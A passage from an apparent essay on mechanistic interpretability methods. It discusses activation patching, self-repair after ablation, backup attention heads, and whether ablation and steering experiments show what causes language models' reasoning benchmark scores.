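In the feed-forward block, the disconnected part of the direction is the part that the block's output weights cancel. In the residual stream, it is the part that three important attention heads don't read. All three patches have similar effects in the residual stream. In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part, which can't influence the output on its own, and replacing the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. The test sentences used different names and wordings from the training sentences, so the direction did not just fit quirks of the training sentences. The search found an effective direction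 even after the researchers had replaced the block's weights with random numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that this is an illusion. They apply the test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees produces the output. When they remove the disconnected part of that direction, the patch from 5 into 1 produces 1.8 instead of 5, so a good direction seems to fail the test too.

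This calculation depends on the direction becoming shorter when we remove its disconnected part. If we restore it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally involves, the output is 5 again and the good direction passes. But the bad direction then passes too, because in a network with a single output the two have the same connected part. The small network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. The test did separate the two directions in GPT-2's feed-forward block, which has hundreds of outputs.

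Wu and colleagues' other, stronger objection is that the direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. They regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and report figures of around 85% from their own work on a simple reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that a single component rarely changes an answer by itself, but that three components with effects of this size would.

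For validity, we want to know what produces the model's answers when nobody is intervening, and on that question Makelov and colleagues have the better case. If replacing the entire block doesn't weaken the right answer, and random weights work just as well, the block is an unlikely source of the information. They advise searching in the residual stream, which every later component has to read from, and checking what role a direction plays in the computation before trusting it.

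### Mappings that can match anything

Any claim that a network follows an algorithm needs a mapping between the two, which specifies, for example, which activations count as "the sum of the first two numbers". Distributed alignment search ordinarily uses linear mappings, which match the algorithm's variables to directions in activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine what happens if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, as long as it is reversible.

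They prove that almost any algorithm for a task then matches almost any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs lead to different activations in every layer, that for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that could produce it, and that the algorithm's steps can be fitted to the order of the layers. These assumptions are fairly mild for language models.

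The addition task shows why the result holds. If every problem produces a distinct pattern of activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify both 2 + 3 + 4 and 6 + 1 + 5 from their patterns. It can then compute the algorithm's answer, 11, and select an activation that makes the network output "11". The prediction comes true, but the mapping has done the addition. Sofia did something similar when she accepted as interventions only the actions whose results fitted her theory.

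Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings for Pythia, a family of small language models built for research, using the same kind of sentences about two people as in the GPT-2 experiments. The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a complicated mapping, interchange accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. So a perfect score in such an experiment needn't reflect anything the model has learned.

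The paper itself provides evidence for two replies. The first is to test the mapping on new material. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the mapping failed, as we would expect if its earlier success came from memorisation. However, this check would not have detected the dormant route in GPT-2, which worked with new names. The second reply is to allow only simple mappings. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but they can't justify allowing only linear mappings in general, and there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly.

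A control experiment helps whichever mapping one prefers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. If the random network also appears to add in two steps, the result for the trained network is weak evidence. The paper calls this a low bar, since several incompatible explanations may pass it.

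### From a component to an attribute

If an experiment passes all these checks, it supports a narrow causal claim. For example, on prompts about landmarks, replacing this block's output with its value for another landmark lowers the model's preference for the right city by 3. With zeros as the replacement, the drop in the first example would have been 10.5. With accuracy as the measure, there would have been no drop, since the model still outputs "Paris" when the difference is 1. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that researchers often leave such choices implicit. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching gives no evidence about behaviour on other kinds of prompt.

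To draw a conclusion from this about an attribute such as geographical knowledge or the ability to add, the researcher first has to show that the component does the same job wherever the attribute is supposed to matter. For example, an activation that carries the intermediate sum in "2 + 3 + 4" should also carry it in a word problem about trays of rolls. If it doesn't, her finding applies to only one format.

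But even a result that holds in every format wouldn't show what would happen to the score if the attribute changed, because patching changes the information a model is working with and leaves its ability alone. The experiment depends on that ability, since the model answers 11 after the swap by correctly adding 4 to the 7 it has been given. Such a patch is still good evidence about the response process.

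The researcher therefore also has to make the model better or worse at the step she has identified, and confirm the change independently of the benchmark. If she ablates the activation that holds the intermediate sum, the model should start to fail at sums of three numbers but still solve sums of two. If it fails at both, she has probably damaged more than its ability to hold an intermediate result.

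## What does an ablation show when the rest of the network compensates?

An ablation can leave a model's answer almost unchanged even though the ablated component was mainly responsible for it, because other components compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Someone who removes some of the components a model uses for reasoning and sees no drop on GSM8K might conclude that reasoning doesn't affect the score, when another part of the network has taken over that function.

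### How researchers found the backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found self-repair while working out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Anna, Tom and the ball. They identified three attention heads that attend to the right name and copy it to the output, and called them name movers. To check that they hadn't missed any, they replaced the outputs of all three with averages over similar sentences about unrelated people. The model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, and eight other heads were now doing the copying.

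They guessed that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. On 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

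Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from narrow tasks to ordinary text. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and very uneven. When they ablated a head, the rest of the network might restore nearly all of the lost effect on one token and none of it on the next, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. So a small average effect can hide large effects in both directions on individual tokens.

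### Two heads and one answer

Suppose head A in a network adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. Head B is a backup that adds nothing while A works, but adds 2.5 when A is ablated.

| Heads removed | A adds | B adds | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | – |
| A | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. For A, that is −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5.

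Someone who removes one head at a time will conclude that A matters a little and B doesn't matter. The conclusion about A is wrong, since A supplies the whole 3 in the intact model. If B were a perfect backup, removing A would have no measured effect, and A would look irrelevant too. The conclusion about B is half right, because B contributes nothing to the intact model's answer, but the model's ability to answer without A depends on it.

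Philosophers have long known that removing a cause may not change the outcome if there is a backup. Suppose Suzy throws a rock that shatters a bottle, and Billy has thrown one that would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the shattering, although the bottle would have shattered without it. Philosophers call this preemption, and distinguish it from overdetermination, where both rocks hit at once and each would have been enough. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) classifies backup heads as cases of preemption, and warns that ablation-based methods probably miss many causes.

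*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example that is closer to the network. A bank refuses Alice a loan because she is a woman, without checking her credit. Her credit is bad, so if she had been a man, the bank would have checked it and refused anyway. To show that her gender was the cause, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's method holds part of the actual situation fixed, here the fact that Alice didn't fail a credit check. A man who hadn't failed one would have got the loan. The equivalent in the network is to remove A while holding B at 0, which lowers the logit by 3.

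*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) raises the question, about Billy's throw, of why we should care what would happen without the backup when the backup is there. I think the answer depends on what we want to know. We should ignore the backup if we want to know what produced the model's answer, but leave it in place if we want to know whether losing A would lower the score.

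### Where the lost logits come from

Some self-repair comes only from rescaling. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose A contributes 3 to a logit of 8, and removing it lowers the divisor from 1 to 0.9. The new logit is 5 / 0.9 ≈ 5.6, so the logit falls by 2.4 instead of 3, even though no other component has changed its output.

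Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. It seems to matter less on narrower tasks. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed GPT-2's name movers while keeping the divisor at its original value, and the backups still gained about 80% as much importance as they did when the divisor could change.

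A second mechanism involves components that normally work against the answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logit of a word if the model is about to repeat it from earlier in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In sentences about two people, such heads suppress the right name because the name movers are predicting it. When the name movers are ablated, these heads have little to suppress, which offsets part of the ablation's effect. The paper found that two suppressing heads account for 39% of the self-repair in this task.

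Calling this "repair" is a little misleading, because nothing takes over the removed head's function. Suppose one head adds 3 and a suppressor responds by subtracting 2, for a net contribution of 1. When the first head is removed, the suppressor stops, and the net contribution falls to 0. The loss of 1 equals the head's net effect in this network. In the example with A and B, by contrast, the model still gets strong support for the right answer from somewhere else. The size of the loss alone can't distinguish the two cases.

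The eight backup heads in GPT-2 do take over when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues found that the backups attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so they copy it more when the name movers are gone. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

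Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, deny that anything switches on. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues turned this signal down in steps, from its normal strength (a dose of 1) through neutral (0) to the signal for the opposite verdict (−1). A backup that waits for a failure should do nothing at first and then jump. Instead, the later units mostly followed a straight line:

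contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, meaning that these units supported the right verdict more, or opposed it less, as the signal got weaker. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present.

The straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task. It is weaker evidence that the units all contributed negatively to the answer beforehand. Head B could follow such a line without ever contributing negatively. With a baseline of 2.5 and a slope of −2.5, it would add 0 at full dose, 1.25 at half dose and 2.5 when the signal is gone. The total contribution of GPT-2's documented backups was already positive before Gong and colleagues removed any name movers, and it grew as they removed more.

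Ahmad and colleagues also argue that an ordinary ablation changes a neuron's signal by an amount nobody chose. For example, a neuron might output 4 for a true statement and 6 for its false counterpart. The neutral value is 5, so the usual signal for "true" is 1 below neutral. Setting the neuron to zero puts it 5 below neutral, which is five times the usual signal for "true", although the researcher meant to remove the signal. If the model still calls true statements true, that is hardly evidence that another part of the network compensated.

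### Larger models repair less

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair into its parts exactly. They start from the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose and subtract whatever the rest of the network restores:

loss in the output = lost contribution − released suppression − response of other components − rescaling

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten most important name-copying heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from released suppression and 0.51 from the response of other components, leaving about 0.14 for rescaling.

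They then removed a similar amount of direct contribution from six Pythia models of different sizes. They repeated the ablation with the main backup heads held at their original outputs, and again with the suppressing heads held fixed as well. Three of the models show the range of results, in logits:

| Model | Lost contribution | Loss in output | Loss, backups fixed | Loss, backups and suppressors fixed |
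|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Ablating the heads slightly improved the smallest model's performance, while about two thirds of the damage remained in the largest. Much of the difference comes from heads that suppress the right answer. They normally lower its logit by about 1.1 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest has far more suppression that can be lifted. The largest model still has backups, since its loss grows by 0.30 when they can't respond, but they restore less overall.

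This result comes from one task, and even a model with 12 billion parameters is small next to the leading commercial models. If the trend continues, ablations will be easier to interpret in large models than the early work on GPT-2 suggested. The trend also makes it harder to compare models. If we used the drop in output to measure how much a model relies on copying names, we would conclude that the largest model relies on it heavily and the smallest not at all, although the ablation removed about the same contribution from both.

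A network can also compensate for changes to its weights, not just for deleted activations. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in the smallest model at low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

### Removing the backup too

The obvious remedy is to ablate A and B together. The joint loss is 3, while the single losses add up to only 0.5, and the excess of 2.5 reveals the backup. In GPT-2, Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

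Joint ablation requires knowing which components to remove together. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by removing A first, testing every other head once, and ranking the heads by how much their importance grows. B's effect grows from 0 to 2.5, while that of an irrelevant head stays at 0. They also prove that this extra step is sometimes unavoidable, because a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every measure of single components in the intact model.

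In GPT-2, a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. Removing other sets of three heads first, chosen to do similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%, which is no better than chance. So the method finds backups for the particular heads it removes, not just heads that become important in any damaged network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* reports something similar for a vision model, where compensation depends on what the removed block computed and not on the size of the disturbance. The evidence is weaker outside GPT-2. The rankings agreed with direct measurements of repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average correlation across the twelve was only 0.12.

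Removing several components together can lower accuracy by much more than the sum of their separate effects, even if none of them compensates for the others. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that, in networks trained to sort, removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1% each, while removing them all lowered it by 43.8%. The paper attributes this to redundancy, but effects that add up can produce the same pattern. If the right answer's logit leads by 3 and two components each contribute 2 to that lead, removing either one leaves a lead of 1 and the answer stays right, but removing both leaves −1 and the answer is wrong. Each removal lowers the lead by 2, but accuracy changes only when the lead falls below zero. This is another reason to prefer logit differences to benchmark scores.

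A drop in performance also becomes less informative as an ablation removes more components. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed all 18 layers of one type from a 24-layer model. The model's average score on five benchmarks fell from about 0.48 to 0.20, and removing 18 layers at random had the same effect.

### Holding the rest of the network still

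A researcher can hold B at the output it had before she removed A, instead of removing B too. This is Halpern's method, and it gives the right answer in the example, 3. It also shows whether a suspected backup compensates for the removal. When Gong and colleagues did this with GPT-2's eight backups, the preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57.

The method assumes that the resulting state makes sense, but B now behaves as if A were present when it isn't. This combination may never occur on a real input, and the components that the researcher hasn't held fixed can still react to it. In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the ablation removed 0.89 logits of direct contribution, but the output fell by 1.77 logits when the backups and suppressors were held fixed. The extra 0.88 logits must come from how the rest of the network responded.

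Self-repair does not distort direct effects, because the researcher can calculate them from A's output in the intact model. But direct effects miss heads that work only through later components, overstate the importance of a head when a suppressor cancels its output, and give B a value of 0.

It seems best to use these methods together. In the example, A has a direct effect of 3 but a total effect of 0.5, which suggests that something downstream is compensating or suppressing. Removing A and then testing the other heads points to B, and holding B fixed confirms that B was responsible.

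### When the benchmark score doesn't fall

A researcher thinks she has found the component that lets a model reason through several steps. She ablates it, and the model's GSM8K score stays at 80. This is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't cause the score.

The ability may belong to a larger set of components. If A and B do the same thing in the same way, a model without A can still do it. The ablation then changed a component but left the attribute as it was, so it wasn't an intervention on the attribute and can't count against condition (b). It would help to check independently whether the model still does well on other problems that need several steps. If it does, she should look for backups and enlarge the set.

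The model may also have reached the same score by another process. Of the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, only four closely resembled the name movers before the ablation. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favoured the name that occurs twice, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. In the baker's problem, a model that can no longer keep track of what the numbers refer to might instead multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third. This gives 4 × 12 − 30 = 18, which is right. If the problem first mentions that thirty rolls were sold, the same rule gives 30 × 4 − 12 = 108. If most items had the usual order, the change in process would not be visible in the total score, but it would be visible in the answers to a few reordered items.

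Such a result would show that a model can do well on the benchmark without reasoning, which is a reason to doubt that differences in score between models reflect differences in reasoning. It wouldn't show that the intact model had been using the rule, because its answers might have come from reasoning, just as the bottle broke because of Suzy.

An ablation may also have little effect because the researcher intervened too late in the network, even if no backup compensates. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied image classifiers that rely on a misleading cue, such as a water background behind a bird. They replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from a matched image without the cue. In early layers this removed most of the cue's influence on the answer. In later layers it often changed little, because the information had already spread to other locations. They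 conclude that the original location no longer controls the answer, but not that the classifier has stopped using the cue.

Null results are more convincing when several kinds of intervention agree. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examines a model of gene activity with 324 attention heads. Ablating the heads that best matched known relations between genes didn't make the model's predictions worse. Scrambling attention patterns and ablating feed-forward blocks also gave null results. Removing 20 random heads did make the predictions worse, which shows that the test was sensitive enough to detect damage.

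A null result on a benchmark would be meaningful evidence if the researcher had also removed the backups and the model then failed independent tests of reasoning. If the model still scored 80 on GSM8K, the benchmark would not be measuring reasoning in that damaged model, regardless of what had produced the original score.

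## Have interventions found an internal cause of reasoning scores?

Many ablations lower a reasoning score, sometimes to zero. Borobia and colleagues saw this in two small hybrid models, which combine attention with a second mechanism that uses less computation to bring in earlier text. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 35 of 100 GSM8K problems when intact. Ablating its attention layers reduced this to zero, as did ablating the layers that use the second mechanism. Falcon-H1-0.5B solved 40 problems when intact, none without attention, and 3 without the second mechanism.

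These ablations didn't isolate reasoning, because they also removed most other abilities. On MMLU, where guessing among four answers scores 25%, Qwen dropped from 49% to 21% without attention and to 25% without the other layers. On a set of science questions, it dropped from 74% to 23% and 26%, respectively. Good evidence would need an independent check that reasoning changed, a predicted change in the score, specificity and a matched control. In this experiment's control, removing the same number of random layers did about as much damage.

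### Why a fragile score is weak evidence

GSM8K scores may fall further than scores on other benchmarks even if the damage is unrelated to reasoning, because the model has to write out a whole solution. Suppose a solution takes 50 small steps, such as copying a number or finishing a word, and one error in any step makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the problems. If an ablation lowers its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves 0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of them. On a test where each answer takes one such step, the same ablation lowers the score from 99% to 90%.

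Real models can recover from some errors in their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the written reasoning of nine models partway through, for example by adding a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. The models had originally solved all of these problems, and most of the time they still reached the right answer. But these interventions changed only the text, whereas an ablated network has to correct its mistakes with damaged parts.

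So a fragile score, one that falls under many kinds of damage, doesn't show that any of the damage was specific. To find that out, we have to compare several interventions on the same set of tests. Borobia and colleagues also removed each mechanism from only a third of Falcon's 36 blocks at a time, and the middle third gave an interesting result:

| Removed from the middle 12 blocks | MMLU | Science questions | GSM8K |
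|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 74% | 40% |
| Attention | 44% | 56% | 0% |
| The cheaper mechanism | 45% | 59% | 28% |

The two removals lower scores on the other tests by similar amounts, so each is a rough control for the other, but only removing attention reduces the GSM8K score to zero. Borobia and colleagues used just 50 GSM8K problems, but the difference between 0 and 14 correct answers is too large to be luck. They suggest that attention in the middle layers is critical for chains of mathematical reasoning.

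That may be right, but attention also lets a model copy numbers out of the question and imitate the eight worked examples in the prompt. A model that could do neither would fail GSM8K however well it reasoned. Researchers could check this independently with short reasoning problems that have one-word answers and no numbers. If the model still solved those without middle attention, it probably lost something other than reasoning.

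### Choosing heads by what they do

It is better to first predict which components should matter and then test the prediction. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) rank attention heads by how they combine information. Two heads together can provide information that neither provides alone. Similarly, if a lamp is on only when two switches are in different positions, you need to see both switches to know whether it is on. Two heads can also duplicate each other's information, like two clocks that show the same time. Zhang and colleagues recorded the strength of every head's output while a model solved ten GSM8K problems, and estimated how much of each kind of information every pair of heads had. Heads with a lot of the first kind rank high.

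They then removed more and more heads from Google's Gemma 3 12B. Its GSM8K accuracy fell fastest when they started with the high-ranking heads, more slowly with random heads, and most slowly with the low-ranking heads. They report much the same order in three Qwen models and one Llama model. The ranking doesn't use accuracy, so this prediction could easily have failed.

The control is weaker than it looks because the high-ranking heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads came from almost the whole network. If damage to middle layers is generally worse, we would see the same three curves even if combining information played no part. Random heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison. Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of removing heads only on GSM8K, so we can't say what else the models lost.

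They do have separate evidence that the middle layers carry abstract rules. A classifier trained on these layers' activations to recognise the pattern ABBA in strings like "cat dog dog cat" also recognised it in strings made from entirely different words. Testing whether removing the high-ranking heads also stopped a model from continuing such patterns would have been a good independent check.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses much simpler problems, which make it clearer what a head might be doing. A typical prompt gives the facts "A is True, B is False" and asks for the value of "not A or not B". The problems cover eleven rules of logic, and about half of them need an intermediate result. Chen and colleagues sort heads into three roles by what they attend to. Splitting heads attend to the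 commas between parts of the prompt, transmission heads gather information within a part, and fact-retrieval heads attend to the words "True" and "False".

For each role, they applied mean ablation to the most important heads and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the wrong one. In Qwen3-14B, with the facts at the start of the prompt, this changed as follows:

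| Heads ablated | 8 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-retrieval | −0.24 | −0.74 |
| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.39 |
| Random heads with no role | +0.02 | +0.04 |

The selection procedure explains much of the striking contrast with random heads. Chen and colleagues first looked for heads whose removal lowered support for the right answer, then sorted those heads into roles. They drew the random heads from the rest. The comparison therefore shows that heads that were important on one set of prompts are also important on new prompts, but it doesn't establish that they matter because of their roles. The differences between roles are more informative, since all of those heads passed the same selection. Splitting heads matter less than the other two kinds at every size.

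In Mistral-7B, even the contrast with random heads fails, because removing random heads also badly damages accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing eight heads of any role lowers accuracy from about 60% to about 55%, and removing more makes almost no further difference. There are only two possible answers, so the damaged model may be giving the same one nearly every time. Chen and colleagues suppose that all four models use the same mechanism, and that it is cleaner in models with spare capacity. This is possible, but the Mistral ablations do not support it. No result could count against a shared mechanism if clean contrasts are treated as evidence for it and failed contrasts as signs of limited capacity.

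### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Chen and colleagues' patching experiments are better evidence, because they follow one fact through the network. Changing "B is False" to "B is True" flips the answer to the example above. The researchers ran the changed prompt and copied in activations from the original. In the early layers, this restored the original answer when they patched the position of the truth value itself. In the middle layers it worked best at the end of the logical expression, and in the late layers at the end of the prompt. (The late result is unsurprising, since by then the final position more or less holds the answer.)

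In separate ablations, Chen and colleagues put the expression before the facts, and the facts still mattered in earlier layers than the expression did. This suggests that the network doesn't just handle the parts of the prompt in the order in which they appear. Chen and colleagues also found that on harder problems, the late layers depended more on the positions of the original facts.

An experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, gives the clearest view of a single inference. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have stored this as one association, or it might first get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The researchers found a group of features, or directions in the activations, that stood for Texas. The model answered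 "Sacramento" when they replaced these with the features for California, and "Atlanta" when they used the features for Georgia.

This result meets more of the standard than any of the head removals. The researchers predicted a specific word, "Sacramento", which random damage would almost never produce. Each swap is also a control for the others, because equally strong changes led to different capitals. The model still named a capital, so the intervention changed the intermediate result but not the next step.

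It is less clear how far the result extends. Lindsey and colleagues also found a route from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so even on this sentence the model doesn't rely only on the two-step route. Swaps with places outside the United States needed a stronger intervention. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Like the swapped sums in addition, the swap changes the information the model works with but doesn't change how well it reasons.

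### An edit that spares logic

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did change what a model could do. Their method uses the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Shifting a model's weights slightly in some direction may raise its average loss over a large body of text steeply or hardly at all. A steep rise (high curvature) means that many different texts depend on that direction. If the loss hardly rises, the direction is either useless or important only for a few texts, such as a passage the model has memorised.

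Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature parts of some feed-forward weights in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of passages from its training data word for word. Afterwards it could recite 3.4%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Kind of test | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
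| Questions with a source text to read | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts, without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

One GSM8K problem, about the total number of sheep in three cities, shows what went wrong in mathematics. The edited model wrote the same solution steps as before and correctly worked out that the cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it added these up to 220 instead of 260. It could still work out how to solve the problem but could no longer do the sum. Not every edited solution was this close to the original, but here the written work is independent evidence of which step failed.

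Merullo and colleagues chose the edit for its effect on memorised text, so they didn't build the difference between logic and mathematics into it. They could roughly predict which test scores would fall by checking how strongly the activations on each test interacted with the parts they removed. The control is the weak point, because they compare their edit only with two other ways of suppressing memorised text. A random edit of the same size would show whether mathematics scores fall after any such change to these weights.

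Even so, the result is a problem for treating GSM8K as a pure measure of reasoning. The edit lowers mathematics scores and leaves logic scores about the same. If arithmetic isn't part of reasoning, something other than reasoning has a substantial effect on GSM8K scores. If it is part of reasoning, reasoning has at least two parts that can change separately, like the components of total cholesterol.

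### What a double dissociation proves

A single ability could also explain these numbers. Suppose the logic problems require 40 units of that ability and the mathematics problems require 70. The intact model has 80 units and passes both. If the edit lowers the ability to 60 units, the model will fail mathematics and still pass logic. Henry Molaison's two test scores, taken alone, could be explained the same way.

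Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the results. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model's score after the edit fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but went from 26.1% to 26.3% in computer science. The two subjects were about equally hard for the intact model, so a general loss of ability should have lowered both scores.

Neuropsychologists deal with the problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage lowers the first score and spares the second, while another kind does the reverse. A single ability can't produce this pattern if both scores rise with it, because the kind of damage that left less of the ability would give the lower score on both tests.

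Falcon comes close to an example. With the less compute-intensive mechanism removed from its middle blocks, Falcon scored 45% on MMLU and 28% on GSM8K. With it removed from the last blocks, Falcon scored 54% on MMLU and 16% on GSM8K. The first removal therefore did more harm on MMLU and less on GSM8K. But the GSM8K scores represent 14 and 8 correct answers out of 50, so the difference could be due to chance.

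A convincing double dissociation would show that more than one thing affects the two scores, but not what those things are. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated this on a machine that people understand completely, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s, and removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn to see whether it could still run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. A little under half of the removals made no difference, about as many stopped all three games, and the rest stopped only one or two.

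Some transistors were therefore necessary for Donkey Kong but not for Space Invaders, and others for Space Invaders but not for Donkey Kong. These transistors perform small, general operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need and the others didn't, though a fourth game might have needed them too. A neuroscientist who got the same results from a brain might wrongly conclude that it had a centre for Donkey Kong.

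The double dissociation correctly showed that the games don't all depend on one shared quantity, but it would have been a mistake to name the parts after the games. Researchers could make the same mistake with an attention head whose removal lowers GSM8K scores but doesn't change scores on two other benchmarks. An intervention's effect is specific only relative to the tests that were run. The head might move digits from one position to another, in which case removing it would also lower scores on a test of reading train timetables.

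### Steering towards reasoning

Damage can only show what a model needs. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, instead tried to raise reasoning scores. They had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each MMLU-Pro question requires, and added other benchmarks to each side, with GSM8K under reasoning and a quiz about facts under memory. The direction they used is a simple difference:

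direction = average activation on reasoning questions − average activation on memory questions

They took the activations at the last token of the question, just before the model starts to answer. Adding this direction while LLaMA3-8B answered reasoning questions raised its score on GSM8K from 49.0% to 53.1% and on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro from 24.2% to 33.5%. GSM8K scores rose less in the other three models, by 1.6, 1.1 and 0.8 percentage points. Subtracting the direction improved scores on the memory part of MMLU-Pro.

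Adding the direction improved scores on reasoning questions and subtracting it improved scores on memory questions, so general damage to the model can't explain the results. Hong and colleagues also used a version of GSM8K with the numbers changed, which is a reasonable independent check because memorised answers don't help there. Adding the direction raised scores on this version too, and subtracting it lowered them more than it lowered scores on the original problems.

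The direction may control how the model approaches a question rather than carry reasoning ability. Steering would then change whether the model uses an ability it already has. Similarly, a student told to "work it out carefully" may do better at sums and worse at naming capitals without becoming better at reasoning. Hong and colleagues themselves describe the direction as switching between modes.

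They also tuned the strength of the push on separate questions from the same benchmarks, and their main comparison is with the unsteered model rather than with a random direction tuned in the same way. This matters in one of their smaller experiments, which used 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose activations fell on the wrong side of the divide. After steering, the model got 21% right. But its score started at zero, so any disturbance could only raise it, and random guessing on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, would get about 10% right. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate the two kinds of question, but adds that analyzing one finished model can't show whether the direction stays the same after further training.

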